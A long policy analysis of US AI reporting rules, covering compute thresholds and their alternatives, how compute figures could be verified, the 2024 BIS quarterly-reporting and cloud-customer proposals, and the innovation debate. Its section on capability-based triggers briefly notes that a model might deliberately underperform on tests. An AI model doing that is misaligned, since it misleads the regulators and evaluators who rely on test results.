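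Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released in a given year. It would never go out of date, but it would always cover the same share of models, however dangerous they were. A company also couldn't be sure whether its model was covered until it saw what others had released that year. Heim and Koessler mention another option, a threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the reference, that would be about 5 × 10^25 operations in late 2026. This version is easier to plan around, but it depends on developers disclosing their largest runs, which they have mostly stopped doing.

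### Cost, revenue, research spending and measured ability

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024, he asked whether a rule should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, or whether officials should "evaluate the system's actual risks". He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which compared possible triggers by when a developer can know each figure, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it.

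| Trigger | When the developer knows the figure | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A cloud company with usage records | Misses efficient models and heavy use of inference |
| Training cost | Before training, roughly | An auditor with the accounts | Falling chip prices loosen it every year |
| Company revenue | At any time | An auditor with the accounts | Says nothing about the model |
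| Research spending | At any time | An auditor with the accounts | Points to a company, not to a model |
| Measured ability | After training | Anyone with enough access to the model | Tests are costly and can miss abilities |
| Number of users | After release | The company that hosts the model | Comes too late to prevent early harm |

SB 1047 included a training cost threshold of $100 million, but cost is a worse measure than compute. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger runs over time. A run's cost also depends on accounting choices, such as how a company prices the use of chips it owns.

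Companies already report revenue, which makes it convenient to use, but Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on general facts about a developer. DeepSeek was a small company when it built a highly influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were small too by measures such as staff numbers. A rule based on company size alone would also cover any large manufacturer or bank that was only trying out AI.

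Revenue works better as a second condition, which is how the state laws use it. It spares small firms that happen to train a large model, but it also exempts a new company that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet.

A trigger based on research spending would count the experiments that compute totals leave out, which produce the algorithms that let a developer stay under the compute threshold. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research probably deserves attention whatever the size of its last training run. But total spending doesn't show which of the company's models officials should examine, and a broad technology company would have to separate its AI research from its other work, which would be easy to dispute.

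Measured ability is closest to what governments care about, and Bommasani and colleagues considered it promising, but it has serious practical problems. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the ability is absent, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer. A company could also choose easy tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. Someone also has to decide which models to test. Transformer warned that thorough testing of every new model would be a "death knell for many startups". That is probably too strong, because a government could exempt small firms in other ways, but running thousands of evaluations on plainly harmless models would waste money.

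Another idea is to use effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. If a new model matches an old one that took four times as many operations, its total counts as four times larger. This would answer the efficiency objection, but Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it because researchers don't agree on which performance test to use for the comparison, and because a company would have to reveal how far ahead its algorithms were.

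User counts can identify a model that a whole economy depends on, and the EU's AI Act lists the number of registered business users among the factors that officials may consider. But nobody can count the users of an open model that people download and run on their own machines.

Compute produces a rough list of models early and with little effort, which none of the alternatives does. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute "should not be used alone" and works best, if at all, as a first filter. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the threshold and the measure. Some versions of SB 1047 also covered any model whose abilities were similar to those of models above the threshold. That clause would be awkward to enforce, because a developer would have to work out what "similar" meant. After 2026, however, it looks like the most important part of the design, since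 it is the only part that covers a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The EU has a comparable provision that lets the Commission designate a model below its threshold.

### Whether anyone can check a reported figure

Heim and Koessler wrote that one advantage of compute is that outsiders can verify it. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without seeing the model or its training data. But Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements and found that all three rely on companies' own figures. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is right or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run.

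Rules can fail when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that a great many companies decided an earlier New York rule on AI did not apply to them.

Outright lying about a frontier training run seems unlikely. It would involve hundreds of employees and suppliers, and Transformer doubted that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then deceive the government with a good chance of being caught. A more realistic worry is that a developer whose compute estimates fall on both sides of the reporting threshold could choose the assumptions that give the lower one, and no regulator would be able to tell.

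Cloud billing records are the most readily available check. Providers already log the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn to bill customers and detect fraud. Suppose Meta had rented the 16,384 H100 chips it used for Llama 3.1 and training had taken 67 days. An auditor could calculate from the invoices that the chips performed at most about 9.5 × 10^25 operations. The invoices wouldn't include the utilisation, but even at a poor 15% the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25. The auditor could therefore tell from the invoices alone that the model was above the EU's threshold and below the American one. For a model close to a threshold, the same records wouldn't be enough to tell which side it was on.

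The bigger limitation of cloud invoices is their incomplete coverage. Meta, like several of the largest developers, trains in its own data centres, so there are no invoices from an outside provider. If a company rents from three providers, each provider's invoices would cover only part of the company's compute.

Software classifiers that look at power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and researchers haven't systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise a training run as something else. Electricity use alone is a cruder signal. A large training run draws steady, heavy power for weeks, but so do climate simulations, and no published study gives a false alarm rate.

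Belfield describes a more targeted check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

A counter on the chip itself would be the most direct evidence of training compute. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a developer who wants to cheat. Stronger designs would put security circuits in thousands of places on the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area, or place a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that passes in and out of the chip. Nobody has built a working prototype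 of either. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it. Work that started in 2026 would produce a usable system in the early 2030s at the earliest.

Even a perfect hardware count could not confirm a developer's total on its own, because the experiments and safety tests that the Commission excludes from the total use chips in much the same way as training does. A regulator would also need to compare the count with the developer's own training logs.

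## The proposed quarterly reporting rule of September 2024

The survey of January 2024 collected answers once, but the order called for ongoing reports, so BIS needed a regulation. It proposed one in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, as a new section 702.7 of the rules that govern its industry surveys. Under those rules, a company does not have to report to BIS until it receives a survey, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). Section 702.7 would have required companies above a threshold to report every quarter without first receiving a survey. BIS gave the public 30 days to comment and had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

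### Who had to report, and on what

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", which meant every American citizen and permanent resident, anyone located in the United States, and every organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. The definition of a company explicitly included universities and research centres but, as Winston & Strawn noted, left out subsidiaries. An American company that trained a model through a subsidiary incorporated in Britain might therefore have had nothing to report, although the same work at a British branch would have been covered.

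The proposed rule would have required a person to notify BIS when conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or when planning one within six months. BIS said it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models, but the trigger didn't depend on what the model could do, so a company training a weather model with that much compute would also have had to send a notice. This was a sensible simplification, because the order's definition was hard to apply in advance.

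The second trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. BIS kept that figure from the order but changed the rest of the test. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, without explaining why. Developers usually give each H100 in a training cluster a 400-gigabit link, so the change would have exempted older machines or those with slower links, but few new ones.

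BIS also specified that the speed should be measured "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers quote a peak speed for such work that is twice the ordinary one. BIS dropped the order's requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each, which fell outside the order's interim test, could have counted as one cluster if a fast enough link joined them, though a company might have argued that "data center networking" means the network inside one building. BIS still didn't say which numerical precision to use, so the order's ambiguity remained.

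The new section did not cover models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS said it would cover them in a separate survey, using their lower threshold of 10^23 operations, but gave no date.

### A training run planned for August

Suppose the rule had taken effect in early 2025, and a company planned to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 August. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 58 days and finish at the end of September. The dates of BIS's actions in this example are assumptions, because the proposal set deadlines only for companies.

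| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The firm emails BIS a notice of its plans up to 15 October, which include the August run |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | The firm's answers are due, 30 days after the questions |
| 10 June | BIS tells the firm that its answers are incomplete |
| 24 June | The firm's corrected answers are due, 14 days later |
| 1 July | BIS asks the firm to clarify a point |
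| 8 July | The clarification is due, 7 days later, unless BIS grants an extension |
| 15 July | The firm's next quarterly notice lists the run again |
| 15 October | The firm reports the run as an activity of the past quarter |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | The firm files seven quarterly statements that it has nothing to report |

BIS could have returned incomplete answers as often as necessary, giving the firm 14 days to respond each time. The seven closing statements would have extended the firm's reporting to 21 months after its last substantive report. If it began another large run in that time, it would have had to report that run and restart the seven statements, so a company that continually trained large models would have had to keep reporting indefinitely.

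In this example, officials learn of the run three and a half months before it starts. But a firm that decided on 20 April to train a model and began on 1 May would have finished by the end of June, and its first notice wouldn't have been due until 15 July. Few companies could have organised a run that size in ten days in 2025, but one that already owned a large cluster could have come close. The proposal didn't require firms to wait for BIS's questions before training or releasing a model.

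### What BIS would have asked

The questions had to address four topics. Three came from the order: training activities and their protection, the model weights, and red-teaming results. BIS added a fourth, which covered any other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS also reserved the right to ask about other topics. A company therefore could not tell from the regulation how much information it would have to provide.

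The firm in the example above has no finished model in May, so it would report red-team results for that model in response to later notices. The order had tied those results to testing guidance from NIST, but the proposed section didn't mention NIST or require companies to run any tests. The proposal would therefore have made this gap in the interim rule permanent.

### Confidentiality, penalties and burden

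BIS would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which leaves any decision to publish to the president. The draft rule had companies file their notices by email. BIS called the reports "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store them.

Even if BIS kept the reports secret from the public, it could use them in its own work, which includes running export controls. Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), expected the reports to inform further licensing controls on AI. Winston & Strawn thought the reports would give officials advance notice of activities whose export to China they might want to restrict. Companies would have been describing unreleased models to the agency that decides which American technology may be exported, a stronger reason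 to answer cautiously than the risk of a leak.

The proposal contained no penalties of its own. BIS would have relied on its existing survey rules, under which it can issue a subpoena, and a wilful failure to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Winston & Strawn doubted that these penalties would have much effect. The fine is tiny compared with the roughly $125 million in chip time that a run of 10^26 operations cost, but the possibility of prison might have worried the executive responsible. The firm also warned that the draft borrowed a broad definition of "knowledge" from export control law, which includes being aware that something is highly likely to happen. However, the word appears only in the definitions and not in any of the duties, so it is unclear what effect the definition would have had.

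BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The total comes to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or two weeks of one person's time per quarter, and 1,000 hours each for five. BIS didn't show its calculation, and its open-ended list of questions makes any such figure doubtful. But even several times as many hours would be a small burden for a company training at this scale. The lower estimate of zero looks too cautious, because companies had already told the Commerce Department about large clusters they possessed.

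### The defence-industry justification

To rely on the Defense Production Act, BIS had to explain how the reports would help American industry supply the armed forces. It had some latitude because the Act defines national defence to include homeland security and space, and treats American industry's international competitiveness as part of its ability to support defence.

BIS also said that officials might use the reports to decide whether the government needed to stimulate the development of dual-use foundation models, to judge which models were reliable enough for equipment whose failure could kill someone, and to guide investment in defences against the dangerous abilities that companies reported.

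The first of these uses mattered most in the legal dispute, because it answered Chilson's complaint that nobody planned to use the reports to fix production shortfalls. But BIS offered no evidence of a shortfall, and companies were already spending heavily on such models without encouragement.

BIS also showed little connection between dual-use foundation models and actual military products. It cited military products that already used AI, but said only that these models "could" improve them. That forecast has held up fairly well, since by February 2026 the Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic over the terms for using the company's models.

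The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes adds a few non-standard questions for a particular sector to its ordinary industry surveys, but almost every topic required by section 702.7 was non-standard. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, nevertheless presented the rule in the bureau's press release as building on its "long history" of defence surveys.

### The companion proposal for cloud companies

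Section 702.7 would not have covered a foreign developer that rented American computers unless the developer was located in the United States. On 29 January 2024, three days after sending out the survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models.

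The proposal's legal basis was section 4.2 of Biden's order and *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 concerning foreign hackers who rent American servers. To carry out Trump's order, the proposal would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer's business. The companies would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used.

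The AI part worked through "covered transactions", dealings with a foreign person that resulted or could result in the training of a large model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The cloud company had 15 days to report one after it occurred, or after learning of it. If a foreign company resold the service, the reseller had to report to the American provider, which had 30 days from the transaction to pass the report on. BIS gave examples:

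- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. The provider must report it.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the credits will pay for such a model. This counts as well, although nobody has yet agreed to train anything.
- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and changes made during training give it reason to believe that the model will qualify. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.

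Each report would have included the names of the customer and its ultimate owners, with their addresses, payment details and internet addresses. It would also have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. A cloud company could have found most of this in its own records. But it would have had to ask the customer for two other required items, a description of how the customer protected its model weights and a list of any thefts of weights or source code in the past four years.

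BIS left the technical threshold for later rules, so companies had to comment without knowing how many customers they would need to report. The penalties were far heavier than those for American developers because they came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A civil fine could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the maximum for a $125 million rental would be $250 million. A wilful violation could bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

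The industry response was negative. The think tank ITIF shared the goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns".

BIS never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in a copy from March 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after comments closed on 29 April 2024. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the AI reports but left Trump's 2021 order in place, so BIS could have gone ahead with the identity checks alone.

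US export controls blocked shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still generally rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS had advised since 2009 that a company providing computing capacity is not an exporter, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

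In mid-November 2026, BIS went ahead without the bill and issued an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public is still commenting. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. The rule may face a legal challenge because BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently believing it needed the extra authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

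The licensing threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That many chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. The 2026 rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than a 10^26 threshold would have, but only to those with ties to restricted countries. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it doesn't require a cloud company to tell the government about a French or Indian customer training a frontier model.

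## The argument that reporting chills innovation

Months before BIS proposed quarterly reports, critics were warning that such reports would have a "chilling effect" on AI. The term comes from free-speech law, where it describes people who give up something lawful because they fear the consequences. Applied to AI reporting, it means a company would train a smaller model, drop a project or move abroad to avoid dealing with the government.

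Most versions of the argument came up at the March 2024 House hearing on the executive order. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the reporting requirements would "chill innovation". Chilson answered that they could, because a company would have to choose between growing past the threshold and limiting itself "artificially" to stay below it. He added that companies "absolutely could" move overseas, and that some governments were already courting AI start-ups with lighter rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought investors might hesitate to back a technology if they doubted the government would let it develop. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, cited the 20 state attorneys general, who expected a "nebulous supervisory process" that would discourage development and entrench the largest companies.

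Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, disagreed. She replied that clear baselines would give companies more certainty and help them innovate, according to the transcript published by the House Oversight Committee. Both sides were making predictions, since companies had received the first survey only weeks earlier.

### What the trade groups asked for

The groups that represented the affected companies were much milder. Three of them filed comments with BIS on the deadline, 11 October 2024. They were the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive; and the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), which has nearly 400 members. None of the three mentioned a chilling effect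 or asked BIS to drop the rule.

The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all wanted fewer reports. The Chamber asked for one a year, and the other two for one or two. They also wanted to know whether a company had to describe the same cluster again every quarter, which the draft left unclear. CCIA, in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, asked BIS to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the Chamber wanted the same exemption. CCIA and SIIA urged BIS to have every company count training compute in the same way, following principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. This would have improved the rule, because counting methods can differ widely.

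The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the think tank ITIF, conceded that "knowledge is power" and that the data would help officials understand the industry's strengths and weaknesses. It objected that compute is a poor trigger for reporting and that the requirement would burden open-source projects.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative group that had already sued for records about the order, demanded that the government withdraw the rule. It argued that the reports would "deter innovation by adding unnecessary red tape" and put proprietary information at risk.

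Several advocacy groups thought BIS was asking for too little. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, called for fuller reporting of red-teaming, a confidential channel for employees and a register of large collections of chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have settled the dispute over the Defense Production Act.

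SIIA's letter also gives a rare hint of what BIS asked in its unpublished January survey. The group wanted BIS to put less weight on whether a company would "pause" development, to describe the role of outside evaluators more accurately, and to keep updating the list of benchmarks it collected.

### Staff time

The Chamber surveyed its members and concluded that BIS's estimate, about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, was too low. It said the work would involve staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. If five teams shared the 333 hours equally, each would have about 17 hours a quarter to gather its facts, check them, clear them with lawyers and answer BIS's follow-up questions. That looks low for a company with several large models in development.

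CCIA wrote that BIS "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA wrote that reporting took "considerably more" time, but none of the trade groups offered its own figure. Suppose the work took ten times as many hours as BIS estimated and each hour cost $300, because senior engineers and lawyers did it. Each company would then spend about $1 million a year, or 0.8% of the roughly $125 million in chip time that a single training run of 10^26 operations cost. A company seems unlikely to give up a model of that size to save $1 million.

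The estimate also leaves out the cost of the tests themselves, which is reasonable because the rule didn't require any. A rule requiring particular tests would have cost companies far more, and the argument about burden would have been much stronger.

Delaying a training run can cost a company more than the salaries of the staff who handle reporting, but the proposal let companies keep training while they prepared their answers. CCIA wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. The longer deadline would have been harmless for most questions, but a company could have finished a large training run before its answers were due.

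Annual reports would have left a bigger gap, because a company could have planned, trained and released a model between two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worries about catastrophic risks from AI, instead proposed in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) matching the schedule to the usual length of large training runs and adding immediate reports for significant surprises. CCIA suggested a better way to save time, letting a company with no news confirm that its earlier report still held.

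### Trade secrets

At the March hearing, Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. She asked whether the Commerce Department could protect the "crown jewel secrets" of AI companies, which she said it would receive "on a daily basis". BIS later proposed quarterly notices, but the worry about hacking was fair, especially as BIS planned to collect those notices by email.

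SIIA pointed out that a company might encrypt an attachment and send the password in a second email, but anyone who broke into the recipient's inbox would have both. It suggested a secure website like the one that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses to collect software makers' statements about their security practices. It also wanted BIS to keep the reports on an isolated system and collect only what national defence required.

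Stolen reports might have revealed where a company kept its model weights, how it guarded them and what dangerous tasks its unreleased model could do, though not the weights themselves, which BIS did not plan to collect. This is a serious reason to store the reports securely but a weaker reason to expect less innovation, since a company faces the same hackers whether or not it reports, and a secure website would have cost BIS little compared with what was at stake.

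Freedom-of-information requests were a smaller danger. The Defense Production Act already restricted publication of the reported information, and the freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets. Stating these protections in the rule would have reassured companies without any drawback.

### Fear of restrictions

Huddleston's main worry was that the order pushed innovators towards seeking permission first. She told the subcommittee that companies would have to "submit to government-run red teaming". This was wrong, because section 4.2 required them only to report the results of their own tests, and they did not need permission to train or release a model.

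The fear still had some basis. BIS also runs export controls, and it apparently asked about pauses, which suggests officials were thinking about when a company should stop. If a company reported that its new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, officials would want to act. Reporting makes intervention more likely in such a case, which is a large part of the reason for requiring it. The fair objection is that nobody had set out what officials could do in response to a report, so companies had to guess.

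Chilson predicted that companies would stay under the threshold. Anthropic did train most of its 2026 Claude models below it, but attributed this to better algorithms and was by then recommending a lower threshold. A company trying to avoid reporting would be unlikely to ask for a rule that covered more of its own models.

Moving abroad to avoid reporting would also have been harder than the exchange between Timmons and Chilson implied. A company using a data centre in the Gulf would still have had to report unless a separate foreign subsidiary did the training, and a company that wanted to sell its model in Europe would have faced the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

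### Start-ups and open-source projects

SIIA worried that quarterly reports would burden "emerging start-ups". The Center for Data Innovation was more concerned about open-source projects, in which many people, often in different countries, may work informally on a model that anyone can download. BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed the weights, and such a project may have no clear answer.

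Uncertainty over who owns an open model's weights was mostly a hypothetical problem at the threshold BIS proposed. An informal group of volunteers doesn't have $125 million to spend on chips. The open-model developers closest to that scale are large companies such as Meta, which know who owns their weights. Asking who possesses the weights is pointless once a company has published them, but the company can easily answer. A volunteer who later adapted the model would have had nothing to report unless the adaptation itself took more than 10^26 operations.

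The burden could have spread to smaller developers over time, since chips get cheaper and BIS could have changed the threshold. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that strongly supported the rule, wanted BIS to keep the power to change it. A start-up planning several years ahead couldn't be sure it would stay exempt. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 addressed this with their revenue condition.

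The Center for Data Innovation's other complaint, that compute thresholds miss capable small models, has held up better, as the 2026 Claude models show. The center recommended basing thresholds on performance, as in draft guidelines the US AI Safety Institute had published in July 2024. But performance thresholds would be worse for the developers it wanted to protect, because a rule that catches every capable model would cover a cheap one from a small open-source team as well as an expensive one from Google.

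### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a company could challenge a reporting requirement as compelled speech. The Chamber, CCIA, SIIA and the Center for Data Innovation didn't raise this objection in October 2024. It gained official backing on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which opposes state regulation of AI. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the commerce secretary to identify state laws that might make developers "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment", but it did not name any.

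American courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are stricter when a law makes a company give its views on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

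By that standard, most of what BIS wanted looks safe. The number of chips in a cluster is a fact, and so is the result of a test of whether a model can find software flaws. The state laws are more vulnerable, because a published plan for managing catastrophic risk contains a company's opinions about what is dangerous. But the company writes its own plan, and the plans cover weapons and cyberattacks, which are much less politically divisive than hate speech. The law firm Akerman called the Illinois law "intentionally modest", because it requires developers to disclose their safety policies and have an outsider check that they follow them.

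Speakers at the March 2024 hearing raised a different concern about speech. Mace asked whether companies should have to hand over test results concerning politics or religion. Thierer feared that officials would use such results to pressure companies, and Chilson feared that people would stop using AI to write things the government might dislike. The order's interim list of red-team subjects included neither politics nor religion, and the reports didn't cover users' conversations. But BIS had reserved the right to ask about other topics, and a closed list of questions would have removed doubt about what it could ask.

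The White House repeated the argument in June 2026, even as President Trump invited developers to share their most advanced models voluntarily. It said it was not overseeing "all new models" because this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", 560 The Answer reported in *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. The 2023 order hadn't overseen all new models either, since almost no model had reached its threshold.

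### Models that companies held back

A company that abandons a project because of paperwork has little reason to announce it, so a chilling effect would be hard to observe. Still, the trade groups were well placed to know of one. When they wrote to BIS, companies had been dealing with the January survey for more than eight months, and SIIA knew enough about its questions to suggest improvements. In their letters, SIIA, the Chamber and CCIA named no model that the survey had delayed.

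Companies have held models back for reasons other than reporting rules. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it judged the model too powerful as a cyberweapon, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. A company with no duty to report might have made the same decision.

California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic released several models that advanced the frontier that year. This rules out a drastic chilling effect on one leading developer, but a smaller effect is still possible because nobody knows how many models Anthropic would have released without the law.

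### Companies that came to support reporting

OpenAI's position changed the most. In March 2025 the company asked the federal government to override state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which combined safety reporting with protection from lawsuits over extreme events. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill imposed "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection from liability".

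OpenAI then supported a different Illinois bill, SB 315. Anthropic also supported it and sent representatives to the signing on 6 July 2026. SB 315 demands much more than BIS had. Companies must publish their safety frameworks and pay for an independent audit every year, whereas BIS would have kept the reports it received secret.

Other technology companies continued to oppose the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a fierce lobbying campaign against the bill that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Illinois lawmakers made some concessions. According to the Daily Herald, they postponed the bill's start from 2027 to 2028, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and added procedures to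 protect proprietary information.

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". The company reasons that if enough states pass matching laws, they will create a national standard without Congress, and a developer can prepare one set of documents for all of them. Gizmodo, drawing on reporting by Politico, more sceptically described a state-by-state lobbying effort to make the rules as favourable to the company as possible. Both accounts can be true, and in either case two of the companies with the most to report decided that they could accept a heavier duty than the one BIS had proposed.

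Large developers' support for reporting rules is good evidence that the rules burden them little. It is weaker evidence about smaller companies, because big companies sometimes welcome rules that their rivals find harder to meet. This is less of a concern here because the Illinois law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

Some Republicans also changed their position. In June 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California congressman, challenged Raimondo over the use of the Defense Production Act, and she replied that AI, semiconductors and drones were defence technology in the modern world (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA*, 2024). Two years later Obernolte co-sponsored a federal bill to regulate developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order.

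### The $600 billion estimate

The largest estimate in the debate comes from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), he estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the benefit at up to $269 billion.

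| Step in the calculation | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Forecast of AI's effect on the economy | Goldman Sachs: 0.4 percentage points of growth a year | Penn Wharton: GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Extra federal tax receipts | $204 billion | $561 billion |
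| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The savings on contracts are the assumed productivity gain multiplied by the assumed extra adoption. In November, a 15% gain times 20% extra adoption gave 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. Wagener did not base the 20% on any study of how state laws affect adoption.

The bigger problem with the tax figure is that it credits preemption with all the revenue expected from AI's growth. Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, had forecast how much AI would add to the economy in total. Wagener multiplied that total by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects. In effect, this assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy through 2035 if state laws stayed in place.

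His own 20% assumption gives a much smaller number. If preemption raised AI adoption by 20%, 20 of every 120 units, or one-sixth, would be due to preemption. One-sixth of $561 billion is about $94 billion, which brings the total to roughly $130 billion. Even this total depends on the unsupported 20%. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate still rested on CCIA's assumptions, not on an independent estimate.

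The estimate also has very little to do with safety reports. Wagener worried that 50 states would write conflicting rules for every business that uses AI, and he counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. His data ended that July, before California, New York or Illinois enacted its reporting law.

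## The revocation of January 2025 and what survived it

President Trump ended the reporting duty on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and almost 15 months after Biden had created it. Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. Trump later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Biden's AI order was the 59th entry, section 2(ggg), according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, an online edition of part of the US Code.

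Trump gave no specific reason that day for cancelling Biden's AI order. He began Executive Order 14148 by accusing the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", and his first examples were diversity programmes and border policy. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the AI order in its July 2024 platform, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

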